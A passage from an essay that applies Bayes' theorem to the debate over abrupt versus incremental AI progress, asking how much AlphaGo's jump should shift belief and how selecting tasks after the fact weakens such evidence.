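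Both arguments lack evidence about self-improvement. Human researchers produced the chess and factoring records, so those records are no better evidence about machines doing AI research than AlphaGo is. The incremental side has the advantage of starting from a measured rate, the low rate of jumps that AI Impacts found in other technologies, but that rate describes a world without recursive self-improvement.

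The arguments also differ in how easily evidence can refute their conclusions. The abrupt premise requires only that capability rise abruptly at some point, so smooth progress on fifty tasks could make it less likely but never contradict it. A single jump in one game doesn't contradict the incremental premise either.

### How far one jump should change a person's mind

Bayes' theorem gives a way to put numbers on the dispute. The numbers below are invented. Suppose a person starts out thinking the abrupt and incremental premises equally likely. She believes that a jump like AlphaGo's had a probability of 0.8 if the abrupt premise is true and 0.5 if the incremental premise is true. After seeing the jump, her probability for the abrupt premise is:

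(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.40 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 62%

The result depends on how likely the jump was under each premise. The table keeps the probability under the abrupt premise at 0.8 and varies the other one:

| Probability of the jump if progress is incremental | Probability of the abrupt premise after the jump |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50% |
| 0.65 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 0.3 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 89% |

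Much of the disagreement about AlphaGo is about which row of the table is right. Hanson thought that large gains from a single innovation were rare, but he did not see AlphaGo as an obvious outlier among software products. On his view, the jump barely favours the abrupt premise, as in the top rows. Christiano's argument that a neglected game is an easy place to make a jump supports the same conclusion. AlphaGo should have greatly changed the mind of someone who believed that incremental progress means small steps on every task, a view that belongs near the bottom of the table. Hanson's posts show that he did not hold this stronger view, though Yudkowsky wrote as though his opponents did.

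Anyone who counts a jump as evidence must also count its absence. With the original numbers, a smooth record in Go would have had a probability of 0.2 under the abrupt premise and 0.5 under the incremental one, and would have lowered the probability of the abrupt premise from 50% to 29%. Someone who starts at 50% and sees one jump and one smooth record on unrelated tasks ends at 39%. If this seems wrong, the likely reason is that 0.8 is too high, since most believers in the abrupt premise did not expect 80% of tasks to jump before AI could improve itself.

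Each record is weaker evidence under less extreme assumptions. Suppose a task has a 30% chance of jumping under the abrupt premise and a 20% chance under the incremental one. A jump then raises the probability of the abrupt premise from 50% to 60%, and a smooth record lowers it to 47%. Ten smooth records would lower it to 21% if the tasks were independent, but they rarely are. The same deep-learning methods contributed to the gains in images, speech and Go, so counting those gains as three separate jumps would exaggerate the evidence for the abrupt premise.

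Choosing which task to cite after seeing the results can weaken the evidence further. Suppose researchers follow 20 tasks, and each independently has a 15% chance of a jump under the abrupt premise and a 5% chance under the incremental one. If they had chosen Go in advance as their only test, a jump there would raise the probability of the abrupt premise from 50% to 75%. If a jump on any of the 20 tasks would have impressed them as much, the chance of at least one jump is 96% under the abrupt premise and 64% under the incremental one, so learning only that at least one task jumped raises the probability to just 60%. Yudkowsky wrote in January 2016 that he had already said, but only in private conversation, that an above-trend Go result from a neural network would be a warning sign. If he had named few other signs, he was justified in updating more than people who first thought about Go when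 they read the news.
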